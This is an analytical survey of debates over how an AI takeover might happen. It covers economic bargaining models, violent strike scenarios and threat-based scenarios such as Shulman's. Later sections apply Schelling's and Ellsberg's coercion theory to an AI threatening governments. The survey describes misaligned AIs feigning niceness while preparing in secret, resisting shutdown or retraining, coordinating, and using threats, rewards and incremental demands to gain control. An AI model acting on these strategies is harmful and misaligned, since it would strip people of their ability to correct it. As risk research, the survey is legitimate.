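Goldstein thinks trade could make peace more valuable, an idea he has developed with the legal scholar Peter Salib. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals turn out to be wrong, the company can delete or retrain it, with the backing of the police and the courts. Threatening such an AI with punishment achieves little, since it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

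They model the situation with these payoffs, where an "attack" by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

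A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off wouldn't do much either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable, and whatever AIs gained from it, humans would lose. Courts can enforce small bargains, though, such as computing time in return for a cancer drug. Each bargain benefits both sides, and a war would prevent any future ones.

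In the table, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking peaceful humans. If it expected more than 2,000 from future trade, it would do better to keep the peace. But if humans attacked, its best response would still be to attack, since that brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So each side would also have to trust the other not to attack, and rights alone might not create that trust. Rights would at least give the AI something to lose, which would make ordinary fines and penalties possible.

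Salib and Goldstein restrict the proposal to moderately powerful AIs, because the most powerful ones might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. They think AIs could remain moderately powerful for a long time. Even if AIs were better than people at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by leaving less valuable work to humans.

*AGI & War* gives a reason to doubt that economics rules out a violent takeover. It replies to the economist Garett Jones, who had pointed out that powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. The paper argues that this depends on where wealth comes from. The United States would gain little by conquering Mexico, because most of what Mexico produces comes from the work of Mexicans, and people are hard to control. If AI made human labour cheap, most of the value would lie in natural resources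 and other property, which are much easier to steal. An invader could then kill the population and run copies of its own AIs instead.

This is a problem for Barnett's scenario of a comfortable retirement, in which humans live mainly on what they own. War would destroy less of what the winner wanted, so humans couldn't hold out for as large a share, though this doesn't show that war would be better than a deal. Barnett relies on law to protect humans, but if AIs were very capable, other AIs would probably have to enforce it. As Mohseni points out, humans would then depend on whether those AIs cared about them.

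### Peace on the AI's terms

Suppose that none of these problems arises, and that both sides are rational and well informed and keep their word. Let the AI's chance of winning be 0.99 and its cost of war 0.01. It can get 0.98 by fighting, so a peaceful settlement leaves humans with at most 2%. In general, humans can keep at most

1 − p + a

which is the AI's chance of losing plus what the war would cost it. Their own losses don't strengthen their position at all. The more a war would hurt them, the more they will concede to avoid it.

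Barnett is right that the AI would gain nothing by fighting in this case, but that is because humans have already handed over 98% of the world's resources. An AI that controls that share against human wishes, with no prospect of reversal, has taken over without violence. Humans accept the terms because of what the AI could do if they refused, so this is a takeover by coercive threat. (The model simply assumes that humans believe the threat and believe that the AI will stop at 98%.) The wastefulness of war is therefore a reason to expect threats instead of strikes, but not a reason to expect no takeover.

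One of Barnett's critics made a related point with an extreme example, in which AIs persuade politicians to legalise the heat pollution from their factories, and the factories then multiply across the sea floor until the oceans boil. Barnett replied that he would count this as violent and unlawful. He may be right, but he then has to explain why AIs wouldn't do it, since they might lose very little by boiling the oceans.

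Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees humans at least what they would get if bargaining failed, but not what they had before AI existed, which may be far more. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them at most the fraction of its output that depends on their help plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict. Suppose these are 25% and 5%, and humans need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. They can get up to 30%, so a bargain could leave them at least as well off as before. If the fraction that depends on their help falls to 10%, they can get at most 15%, and no bargain that such an AI would accept makes them as well off as before.

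People's power to damage an AI economy may also weaken as that economy grows. Damage that would cut its output by 5% today would cut it by only 0.05% once the economy was a hundred times larger. Competition between AIs for human partners doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that is indifferent to people won't pay more for their help than the help is worth.

A small share wouldn't necessarily make people poor. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 2% of it would be twice what the whole world produces now. Mohseni accepts that growth would reduce the share of resources needed to support humans, but an AI that neither needs nor cares about them would still lose something by supporting them. Some human needs are also hard to reduce. Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, and an AI with unlimited goals could find other uses for it. An AI that wanted nothing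 humans had could leave them alone.

Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided that the AI's goals are limited and people want only to consume. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it would have to care about them to some degree before it accepted correction. A takeover is the loss of people's ability to correct the AI, and they could lose it even if they received generous pensions.

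## Which model do people who fear takeover assume?

The scenarios written by people who fear an AI takeover only partly fit the decisive-act model. Many end in violence, but before that the AI has usually grown very powerful or found a way to protect itself from attack. The two models therefore don't divide pessimists from economists as neatly as Robin Hanson's economic test for a takeover might suggest, with pessimists assuming a decisive act and economists assuming competition.

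### Six superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the four phases of an AI takeover that Nick Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* (2014). First, researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. Second, the AI soon does most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities grow extremely fast. Third, it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice. Fourth, it acts openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition".

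If the AI kills everyone at the outset, that is a disabling strike. Afterwards it would need machines that could continue its plan.

The AI would already be extraordinarily strong before it struck. Bostrom lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of civilisation combined. Like Hanson, Bostrom compares the AI with everyone else combined, but he compares skills. Only one of the six is about making money, so an AI with 0.1% of world output could have several of the others.

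Critics have questioned whether skill turns into power so readily. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, without giving any animal power comparable to ours. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent computer would be to us as we are to mice, but Davis asks whether it might be more like what an elephant is to a mouse.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an economic objection as a guest contributor to the previous week's notes, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014). He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the method is enormously better. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A reader replied that this threshold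 was too high, since an AI might only have to beat the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose its own to the firm.

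Christiano allowed for one shortcut, though he thought it unlikely. If AI research suddenly turned out to be the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% of them, without having produced anything more. He also granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out war against the unprepared world of 2014, but he expected the world to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked close.

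Christiano puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, according to a later paper on the economics of AI risk. So at least one prominent pessimist about AI has used much the same measure as Hanson.

### Smarter than humanity collectively

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to a pure decisive-act model. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI would kill every human being. They say they worry about machines "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in *Book Review*). Like Bostrom, they describe an AI that exceeds everyone else combined, but in intelligence rather than output.

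Such an AI would still have to make things once its human suppliers were dead. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could start with very little. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review, quotes their description of trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build its own self-replicating factories, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to master the design language of DNA. If they're right, the AI wouldn't need to capture the world economy, because it could grow a new one. In the fictional takeover in the middle of their book, the AI depends on human workers at first and doesn't let humanity die out until it no longer needs them.

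The reviewer thinks the book's opening chapters undermine this. In them, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that nobody can predict in detail what will come out. The reviewer agrees, and says that living things are just as hard to predict, for an AI as much as for us, so past a certain point the AI would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. This seems a good reason to doubt the "week" but a weaker reason to doubt the outcome, since an AI that needed five years of laboratory work could still take over if nobody stopped the work.

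The review also objects to Yudkowsky and Soares comparing the contest to chess, because chess players start with equal pieces, while a rogue AI would begin at "a massive material disadvantage" to governments and large companies. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians had the money and the factories, and none of the physicists gained much political power. People could also ask other AIs for help, so to win, the rogue AI would have to be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

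That last condition is close to Hanson's premise that rivals will have AIs of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares can reject it only if the leading AI gets far ahead before the others catch up, or if the other AIs side with it. They and the economists therefore agree that one AI would need a huge lead, and disagree mostly about how large a lead it can get. In his review of the book, Steven Adler, who has worked in AI safety for nearly a decade, stresses another part of its argument, that a space agency that crashes a probe can try again, but people who lost control of a superintelligence could not.

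### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, has argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, his doesn't depend on the AIs being smarter than people.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He calculates that if somebody trained the first human-level AI in about 2036, the same computers could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer. He thinks they could end up with an economy at least as big as the human one.

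This is very close to the competition model. If the copies' output were proportional to their numbers, they would start with about 7% of the world economy. The arithmetic used for Hanson's argument would then give fewer than four relative doublings for them to match everyone else, instead of ten.

Karnofsky also responds to the objection that rival AIs would keep each other in check. He argues that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. But this assumes that the AIs work together against people, which his critics doubt. Grace points out that AIs could be far more productive than all of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies.

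In Karnofsky's account, the AI copies run on computers that people could attack, so they need somewhere safe to operate. They might get it by acquiring enough destructive power and human allies that governments hesitate to attack them, as governments already hesitate to attack many small countries. This deterrence gives the AIs time to grow. Once they have enough military strength to overpower civilisation, they use it.

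### The point of no return

Pessimists have also argued against using economic output to measure the danger. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, asks when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He calls this the point of no return, and thinks it could easily arrive before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster.

Progress in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two require different abilities. Each would also come after a delay, which for growth is the time the abilities take to spread through the economy. Nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities will arrive together or that the delays will match, so Kokotajlo says the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the events to coincide.

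He lists many ways in which the point of no return might come first. Political or military skill may be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up an economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers but could still direct a political faction. New factories take years to build, and wars often end sooner. Rival governments might hoard their best AI instead of selling its services. Some actors can already destroy civilisation, although none can make world output grow at 9% a year.

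An AI might not have to fight. Kokotajlo thinks it wins once it has neutralised the opposition, because delay then favours it. He wrote in 2020 that the opposition was a small group of researchers who blogged about the danger, and that persuading governments to keep ignoring them looked much easier than transforming the economy.

He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until about 1850. Matthew Barnett, whose case against violent takeover appeared above, added some support from economic history. Technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo raised output in the long run, but adapting to them was costly and may have slowed growth at first.

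When Kokotajlo asked for his view, Christiano objected that "no return" means little until somebody specifies who is trying to return and how hard. If people do only what they would have done anyway, the outcome may be settled long before powerful AI exists. If they acted with unprecedented political will, he thought the economy would probably be growing by more than 100% a year before they ran out of options. He did not think it very likely, on any reasonable definition, that the point of no return would come before a significant acceleration.

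He also gave probabilities for some of the scenarios, warning that he had made them up on the spot. He put about 25% on growth so abrupt that a one-year doubling of the economy starts before a four-year doubling has finished. He put perhaps 10% on AI letting a small group take over the world before it speeds up the economy, and granted that a takeover has one advantage, since fewer people have to adopt the technology. He gave hoarding about 5%, because a country that kept its AI out of the economy would need a very large lead over one that didn't. In a later conversation he added that AI products will take much less time to develop than older technologies did, so companies could speed up the economy with one generation of AI before a much better one arrived.

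Kokotajlo found some of this helpful but didn't change his mind. He still thought most of the risk came from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives first, though he had conceded from the start that his arguments weren't conclusive and that the order could be reversed. His arguments show that an economist who waits for a jump in growth before worrying might wait too long, but they don't show that takeover needs a strike or a threat. An AI that has only persuaded governments to ignore its critics has gained time, and it might use that time to outgrow everyone else.

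Kokotajlo's later work shows how the two can fit together. He co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025. He and his co-authors wrote it one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In the darker of its two endings, the AI wipes out humanity with a new weapon in 2030. By then, a robot economy that people allowed the AI to build has filled the land set aside for it, and the humans are in the way. The scenario therefore supplies a motive, although *Superintelligence review*, an essay by a reader whom this ending disturbed, complains that none is stated.

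In AI 2027, the AI carries out a disabling strike after it has already won by the standard of the competition model. The AI already runs most of industry, so it doesn't have to seize it afterwards. The point of no return comes even earlier, in late 2027, when a committee decides to keep using an AI that it has good reason to distrust. The authors have since revised their estimates of when such powerful AI will arrive, which changes the dates but not the order of events.

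### Shulman's bargaining AI

Carl Shulman gives the fullest account of a takeover by threat, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He supposes that many AI systems want to take over, that they coordinate, and that people have lost control of them without noticing. The AIs can then choose when to act.

If the AIs wait, humans build most of what they need for a takeover. Companies and governments build robots, factories and largely automated armies because each fears falling behind its rivals. Eventually, an army disobeys a human order. The AIs don't need to threaten anyone, because by then the machines they control far outmatch everything people command directly. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* says that writing on AI risk concentrates on swift attacks and overlooks the advantages of patience. That's unfair to Shulman, and to Bostrom, whose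 AI also prepares in secret.

Some AIs might prefer to move early, because people could discover them while they waited or replace them with newer systems with different goals. But an AI that moves early has little industry of its own, and its computers sit in large, identifiable buildings that an air force could destroy. Shulman therefore expects it to favour methods that depend more on knowledge than on equipment. If it could credibly threaten to kill most of humanity, he says, it would be "playing at the level of the superpowers" in terms of mutually assured destruction. A government considering an attack on the server farms would have to decide whether it was willing to lose most of its citizens.

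Patel objected that governments might prefer even that to losing power to the AI for good, since the threat is obviously a step towards takeover. Shulman replied that they wouldn't see the choice so clearly. Refusing would mean certain death now, while giving in would leave them a chance to go on living, to try to catch up, or to accept promises of good treatment that might be true. The AI would also start with a modest demand, that people not interfere while it built robots and factories that could survive without them.

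This is a deterrent threat, and Shulman is careful about how much it achieves:

- "On its own, this isn't enough to takeover everything", he says.
- It would give the AI a significant amount of influence over events.
- It would hold off many of the countermeasures that people might otherwise take.

To get further, the AI has to turn to compellence, and Shulman suggests that it could reward people for giving way. It might begin an attack and offer to protect anyone who surrendered. Everyone could then see that people who submitted lived while others died. Whole states might submit on those terms. The AI could also threaten individual leaders, who might fear for their own lives as well as for their countries.

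Shulman also imagines the AI making deals with governments. If the United States and its allies were ahead in AI, countries that were behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China, might give a great deal to catch up. The AI could offer them its technology in return for land, workers and a site to build robots and server farms under its own control. Shulman says its knowledge might be worth as much as the rest of the planet. Each government would worry about trusting the AI, but some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to verify. Each would also know that if it refused, the leading countries would stay ahead or another country might accept.

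Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman thought the AI would have decent arguments, such as that it had no wish to harm humanity and that treating its partners well would take few of its resources, which might be true. He compared the result to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies did most of the fighting. Better targeting and intelligence from the AI could soon make its allies too dangerous to attack, and the AI's industry would grow on their territory.

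None of these tools is decisive by itself. When Patel suggested that superhuman propaganda might destroy a country's morale, Shulman answered that people resist persuasion and that propaganda was no "magic weapon". He sees the threats, rewards and arguments as tools an AI would use together. He also thinks the threat of mutual destruction may deter an AI less than it deters a state, because an AI might not care about losing most of its copies as long as some survived with the means to rebuild.

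Shulman, who did the most to spell out the coercive threat, put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five. He thinks the threat is only the beginning. In his early scenario, the AI uses it to win a period of safety, during which it builds the industry and military power to complete the takeover. If governments defied the threat in the first month, the AI would have little else to use against them.

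### Takeover without an attack

Some pessimists think AI would not need weapons at any stage. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and choose what to read. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, that dependence disappears, along with much of the pressure to give people what they want. Each change makes others easier. For example, a company that earns its profits without employees can lobby for laws that suit it, and a state that taxes such companies has less reason to listen to voters.

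Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a similar process in economic terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.) Firms hand decisions to AI because it cuts costs, and firms that keep slow human managers lose business to those that don't. Across the economy, this pressure moves the important decisions to machines. Because AI abilities grow much faster than human ones, Growiec and Prettner expect the change to be irreversible.

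They don't leave out force, however. They also expect AIs to seek power for its own usefulness, and say that an AI might gain authority through a conflict with people over energy and raw materials. Extinction could follow immediately or much later. Their formula for its probability is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that AI becomes better than people at every economically valuable task, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ is the chance that goals which start out right go wrong later and can't be corrected. If each is one half, p(doom) is about 19%. A peaceful handover and a violent seizure both count towards p₂, so the formula gives the same answer on either model.

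In these accounts, copying increases the danger of a takeover, whereas Hanson expects it to restrain a rogue AI. Each firm that copies a competitor's AI hands another set of decisions to AI, and a takeover doesn't require any single AI to outgrow the rest.

Growiec and Prettner also reverse the order of events in the competition model. They think human decision-making would hold back growth as long as people remained in charge. Output could grow at the pace of computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year, only after a takeover. The two economists agree with Kokotajlo that control could be lost before growth explodes, though for a different reason.

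### When takeover is easy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what has to be true before an AI would rationally try to take over. It must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help. The attempt must also be worth it. His account of that last condition comes down to something like this:

pS + (1 − p)F > B + I

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is how much it values a successful takeover, F is how much it values a failed one, B is how much it values its best option other than attempting a takeover, and I is how strongly it objects to what the attempt would require it to do.

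Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 (S), a failed one at 0 (F), and behaving well at 0.9. If it doesn't object to the methods, it tries to take over only when its chance of success is above 90%. If failure is as bad for it as success is good (F = −1), the chance must be above 95%. If its objection to the methods subtracts 0.2 from the value of trying, it won't try even when success is certain.

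Carlsmith says the classic arguments, including Bostrom's and much of Yudkowsky's writing, depend heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by a wide variety of methods. This assumption makes almost every other factor in the AI's decision irrelevant. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore how bad failure would be, and one with many methods available can avoid any it objects to. For example, an AI whose training had left it unwilling to kill could choose a takeover that killed nobody.

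Without that assumption, it matters which routes to takeover an AI has. If its only route is to threaten mass killing, a fairly crude aversion to killing might be enough to stop it, but that aversion would achieve nothing if a dozen peaceful routes were open. It also matters what the AI could get without taking over, which is why Barnett's point about how much an AI could earn through trade applies more to weak AIs than to very strong ones. Carlsmith thinks the motives of these weaker AIs deserve much more attention, partly because these AIs could help people make later ones safe.

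Writers who assume that an AI could take over easily also have little reason to say which model they mean, because such an AI could win either by growth or by a strike. The distinction matters most for an AI that is strong enough to be dangerous but not strong enough to win by whichever method it chooses.

### Economists against pessimists

| Writer | Decisive event | Type | What the AI must hold afterwards |
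|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Open action after secret preparation, perhaps killing everyone | Strike | Machinery to carry out its plan |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence kills everyone | Strike | Production that needs no people |
| Karnofsky | AIs with superior numbers and resources overpower humanity | Growth behind a deterrent threat, then force | A safe base, then military superiority |
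| Kokotajlo, 2020 | People lose most of their ability to reduce the risk | Several, including persuasion | Freedom from interference |
| AI 2027 | The AI wipes out humanity in 2030 | Growth, then a strike | The robot economy it already runs |
| Shulman, early attempt | Governments hold back, and some surrender or make deals | Threats and rewards, then growth | Protected territory and new industry |
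| Shulman, later attempt | Automated armies stop obeying | Displacement, then seizure | The industry and armies people built |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No single event | Gradual displacement | Its place in the economy, culture and state |
| Growiec and Prettner | AI makes the key decisions and people can't intervene | Displacement or conflict | Authority, energy and computing power |

The proposed split describes Hanson well and Yudkowsky and Soares roughly, but it fails for most of the others. Growiec and Prettner are economists who think the world is spending far too little on preventing an AI catastrophe. Karnofsky fears a war but expects numbers and resources to decide it. In AI 2027, the killing comes after the economic contest is over.

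Nobody in the table claims that a weak AI could take over with one threat alone. Those who describe a single decisive strike assume the AI's abilities exceed everyone else's combined, while Shulman starts with a weaker AI and describes it using threats to gain time and allies. He and Hanson mainly disagree about whether the rest of the world could restrain a small AI while it grew. Hanson thinks law and competition would restrain it, but Shulman thinks governments might hold back out of fear and that some would help the AI in return for a share of what it could offer.

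## When does a threat of destruction produce obedience?

Shulman's early scenario depends on governments choosing to hold back when an AI threatens them. Most of the theory about when targets make that choice dates from the Cold War. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, set out the basic problem in a 1959 lecture, which the RAND Corporation later published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener then decides whether to punish the victim.

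Punishment usually harms the threatener too, and once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat won't produce whatever the threatener wanted. Schelling takes an example from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet, knowing that he can't tell them anything if they cut his throat. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have much the same problem, because it would lose their labor if it killed them.

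### From the weapon to the message

A threatener must be able to do the harm it threatens, but it needn't be able to hurt the target more than the target can hurt it. Schelling points out that people stop trucks by walking in front of them. The threat must also reach somebody who has something to lose and can respond, so, as Schelling says, it won't work against a vehicle with nobody in it.

A threat produces obedience only if the target understands it. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats tried to warn Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, that he might do his country irreparable damage if he didn't become more reasonable in a dispute with an oil company. They apparently couldn't tell whether he understood them.

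The demand must also be clear. Ellsberg (1970) writes in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* that in 1964 the American government wanted to compel North Vietnam to "stop doing what she was doing" and to leave its neighbours alone. Schelling suspected that the American government didn't know how much control North Vietnam had over the guerrillas in the South, or which kinds of help mattered most to them. North Vietnam might not have known either. If an AI told a government to "serve my interests", even a willing government would have to guess what the AI wanted it to do.

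### What the target compares

Suppose the target has received the threat and understood the demand. Let C be what compliance would cost it, D what the punishment would cost it, and q the probability, in the target's own estimate, that the threatener will punish a refusal. Refusing costs qD on average and complying costs C, so the target complies if

q > C/D

If D is 100, a demand requires q above 1% when complying means a loss of 1 for the target, above 30% for a loss of 30, and above 90% for a near-total surrender with a loss of 90. A bigger weapon raises D and so lowers the threshold, but it may also lower q. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) says a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, and compares such a threat to a long prison sentence for overtime parking.

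A threat of destruction produces obedience only if the target believes that it will be safe if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling once tried to make one of his children behave by warning that he would get angry, but another child ruined the threat by pointing out that "Daddy's mad already". In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) say that scholars have only recently begun to give assurances of restraint the attention they deserve.

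Suppose compliance brings safety only with probability a, and that otherwise the target loses D anyway. Complying now costs aC + (1 − a)D on average, and the target complies if

q > 1 − a(1 − C/D)

| What compliance costs (D = 100) | q needed if a = 1 | q needed if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 30 | 30% | 65% |
| 90 | 90% | 95% |

Small demands lose the most force when the target doubts that complying will keep it safe. A small demand is easy to grant if granting it brings safety, but with a at 0.5 the target is mainly comparing its chance of destruction if it complies, 1 − a, with its chance if it refuses, q. Even if complying required no sacrifice, q would have to be above 1 − a for the target to have a reason to comply. So if people put both q and a at 0.5, the AI can't get them to grant any demand.

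But if refusal means certain destruction, the target does better by complying even when a is tiny, as long as C is less than D. Shulman made this point when he said that giving in would at least leave governments a chance.

Raising one of the two probabilities can lower the other. If an AI would lose nothing by killing people, its threat to kill them is easy to believe, but its promise to spare them is hard to believe. If it depends on human workers, it has a good reason to keep that promise, but its threat looks like a bluff. An AI is best placed to coerce people when it would rather have their help but could manage without it.

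### The option of attacking first

A threatened government can also attack. Ellsberg studied a similar choice in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), where he asked when the Soviet Union might start a nuclear war because it feared an American attack. Attacking first would leave it worse off than peace, but waiting carried the risk of something worse still, being attacked first. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which the two options were equally good:

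critical risk = (peace − striking first) ÷ (peace − being struck first)

If the Soviet government values peace at 100, striking first at 40 and being struck first at 0, the critical risk is 60%. Like C/D, this is a certain loss (60, from striking first) divided by a larger possible loss (100, from being struck first).

Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added a little to American retaliatory power, but they would have been far more useful for striking first than for striking back. The Soviet government would therefore have had more reason to fear an attack and more to gain from attacking first. Weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, would have had the opposite effect.

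An AI's threat against a government can fail in the same way. Suppose the government would lose 40 on average by attacking the AI, including any damage the AI still managed to do. It would then rather attack than accept a demand that meant losing more than 40, even if it were certain that the AI would punish a refusal. The AI could get the demand that meant a loss of 30 but not the one that meant a loss of 90, and making its threat more credible wouldn't help. To get more, it would have to increase the government's losses from an attack or make an attack less likely to work.

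### Making the threat believable

Ellsberg listed four ways to make an implausible threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something that it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. (Hitler, he added, managed the last by being irrational.)

Schelling's best example of apparent irrationality is a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies bombs to anarchists. He walks freely past the London police because he carries explosives in his jacket, with his hand on the trigger. He says he is safe because people believe he would use the explosives, not because he has them. His threat deters the police from arresting him, but it doesn't make anyone in London obey him.

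A threatener binds itself by giving up the ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps coming. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the last point at which one party could still avoid a collision and the other couldn't. A threatener wants to leave that chance to its opponent. Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence*, recalls Schelling's advice for the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. The first driver needs to be sure that the other sees him do it and hasn't done the same.

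A threat of destruction works more easily for deterrence, which prevents an action, than for compellence, which forces one. A tripwire can set off an explosion out of all proportion to whatever it protects, because nobody touches the wire if the threat works. But if I hold a bomb and say I'll throw it unless you move, you may not believe me until I've thrown it, so compellence often relies on pressure that has already started. An AI could in principle set up an automatic punishment with a deadline, but then a late reply, or an order that nobody could carry out in time, would lead to the same disaster as a refusal.

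If a threat fails, both sides would also like a way out of the commitment before anyone carries it out, but any way out that the target can see makes the threat less credible. Schelling therefore recommended leaving as little as possible to the threatener's judgement, and he regretted that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves.

Another solution is to threaten a risk of destruction. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). Payne retells Schelling's example of two people roped together at the edge of a cliff, one of whom intimidates the other by dancing close to the drop. Nobody would believe a threat to jump, but the dancer might slip and pull the other person down too.

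A sane actor can't easily threaten to destroy the world when the target would lose only 1 by complying. It can more plausibly create a 2% chance of destroying it, which by the first formula is enough if the target trusts the actor. But if the target held out through fifty contests that each carried a 1% risk, the total chance of disaster would be about 40%, and the disaster might harm the AI too. The risk also has to be outside the threatener's control, so an AI known for never making mistakes would struggle to persuade anyone that it might make one.

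Targets can commit themselves too. A government might carry out the forbidden act before the AI can make its threat, or share the danger with allies in advance so that the threat loses its force. It might even make itself unreachable. Schelling suggests a "perhaps impractical" law under which the authorities could lock up a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that nobody could receive the ransom demand. The government has to take these steps before the AI irrevocably commits itself, because after that, refusing to comply only makes the disaster certain.

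### Asking for everything

A takeover by threat needs people to surrender nearly everything, which is the hardest demand to enforce. With C at 90, people have to be more than 90% sure that the AI would punish a refusal, even if they trust it completely to spare them afterwards. It is also harder to trust, because people who have handed over their armies and factories can't do anything if it breaks its promise. Some people would rather risk death than live under an AI permanently, and if C is greater than D for them, they would refuse even if they were certain the AI would carry out its threat.

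The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* examines why US coercion often fails, even though the United States should in theory threaten only states that it expects to give in. One reason it gives is that policymakers mismatch demands and threats. Some demands are so severe that meeting them would endanger the target's survival.

Surrender is also hard to hide. A state that obeys a deterrent threat can say that it never meant to do the forbidden thing, but Schelling notes that the Soviet Union couldn't claim it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. The humiliation of visibly giving in adds to C. A vague or private demand can therefore be easier to accept, even though it causes confusion. But no government could hand over a country secretly.

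People within a government may also differ in their C and D, so it can't always be treated as one person. Schelling says that coercing a government may require a change in who holds power. Japan's surrender in 1945 resulted as much from shifts of authority inside its government as from individuals changing their minds. Schelling thought that some of Hitler's generals could be coerced but Hitler couldn't, and the generals' plot against him failed. An AI that demanded a country's surrender would be asking the country's leaders to give up their positions, and those with the most to lose might be the ones who decided.

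### A little at a time

But an AI needn't demand everything at once. Ninety demands that each involve a loss of 1 add up to the same surrender, and the first requires q to exceed only 1%. Schelling calls this "salami tactics", in which the intruder starts with something too small to provoke a response and increases it so gradually that there is never a clear moment to resist.

Small steps also make assurances easier to believe. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first. If they split the sum into many small payments, each can test the other while risking little money, and both can see that cheating would end a valuable arrangement. An AI that asked for something minor and then did no harm would give people some reason to trust it next time. It could also split up its punishments, since it would lose less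 by carrying out a small one, and doing so would make its next threat easier to believe.

The weakness of this plan is that people can foresee its outcome. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) asks why states' compellent threats against much weaker opponents fail so often. He argues that a target damages its reputation by appeasing an aggressor, so it has a reason to resist even when the immediate demand is easy to meet.

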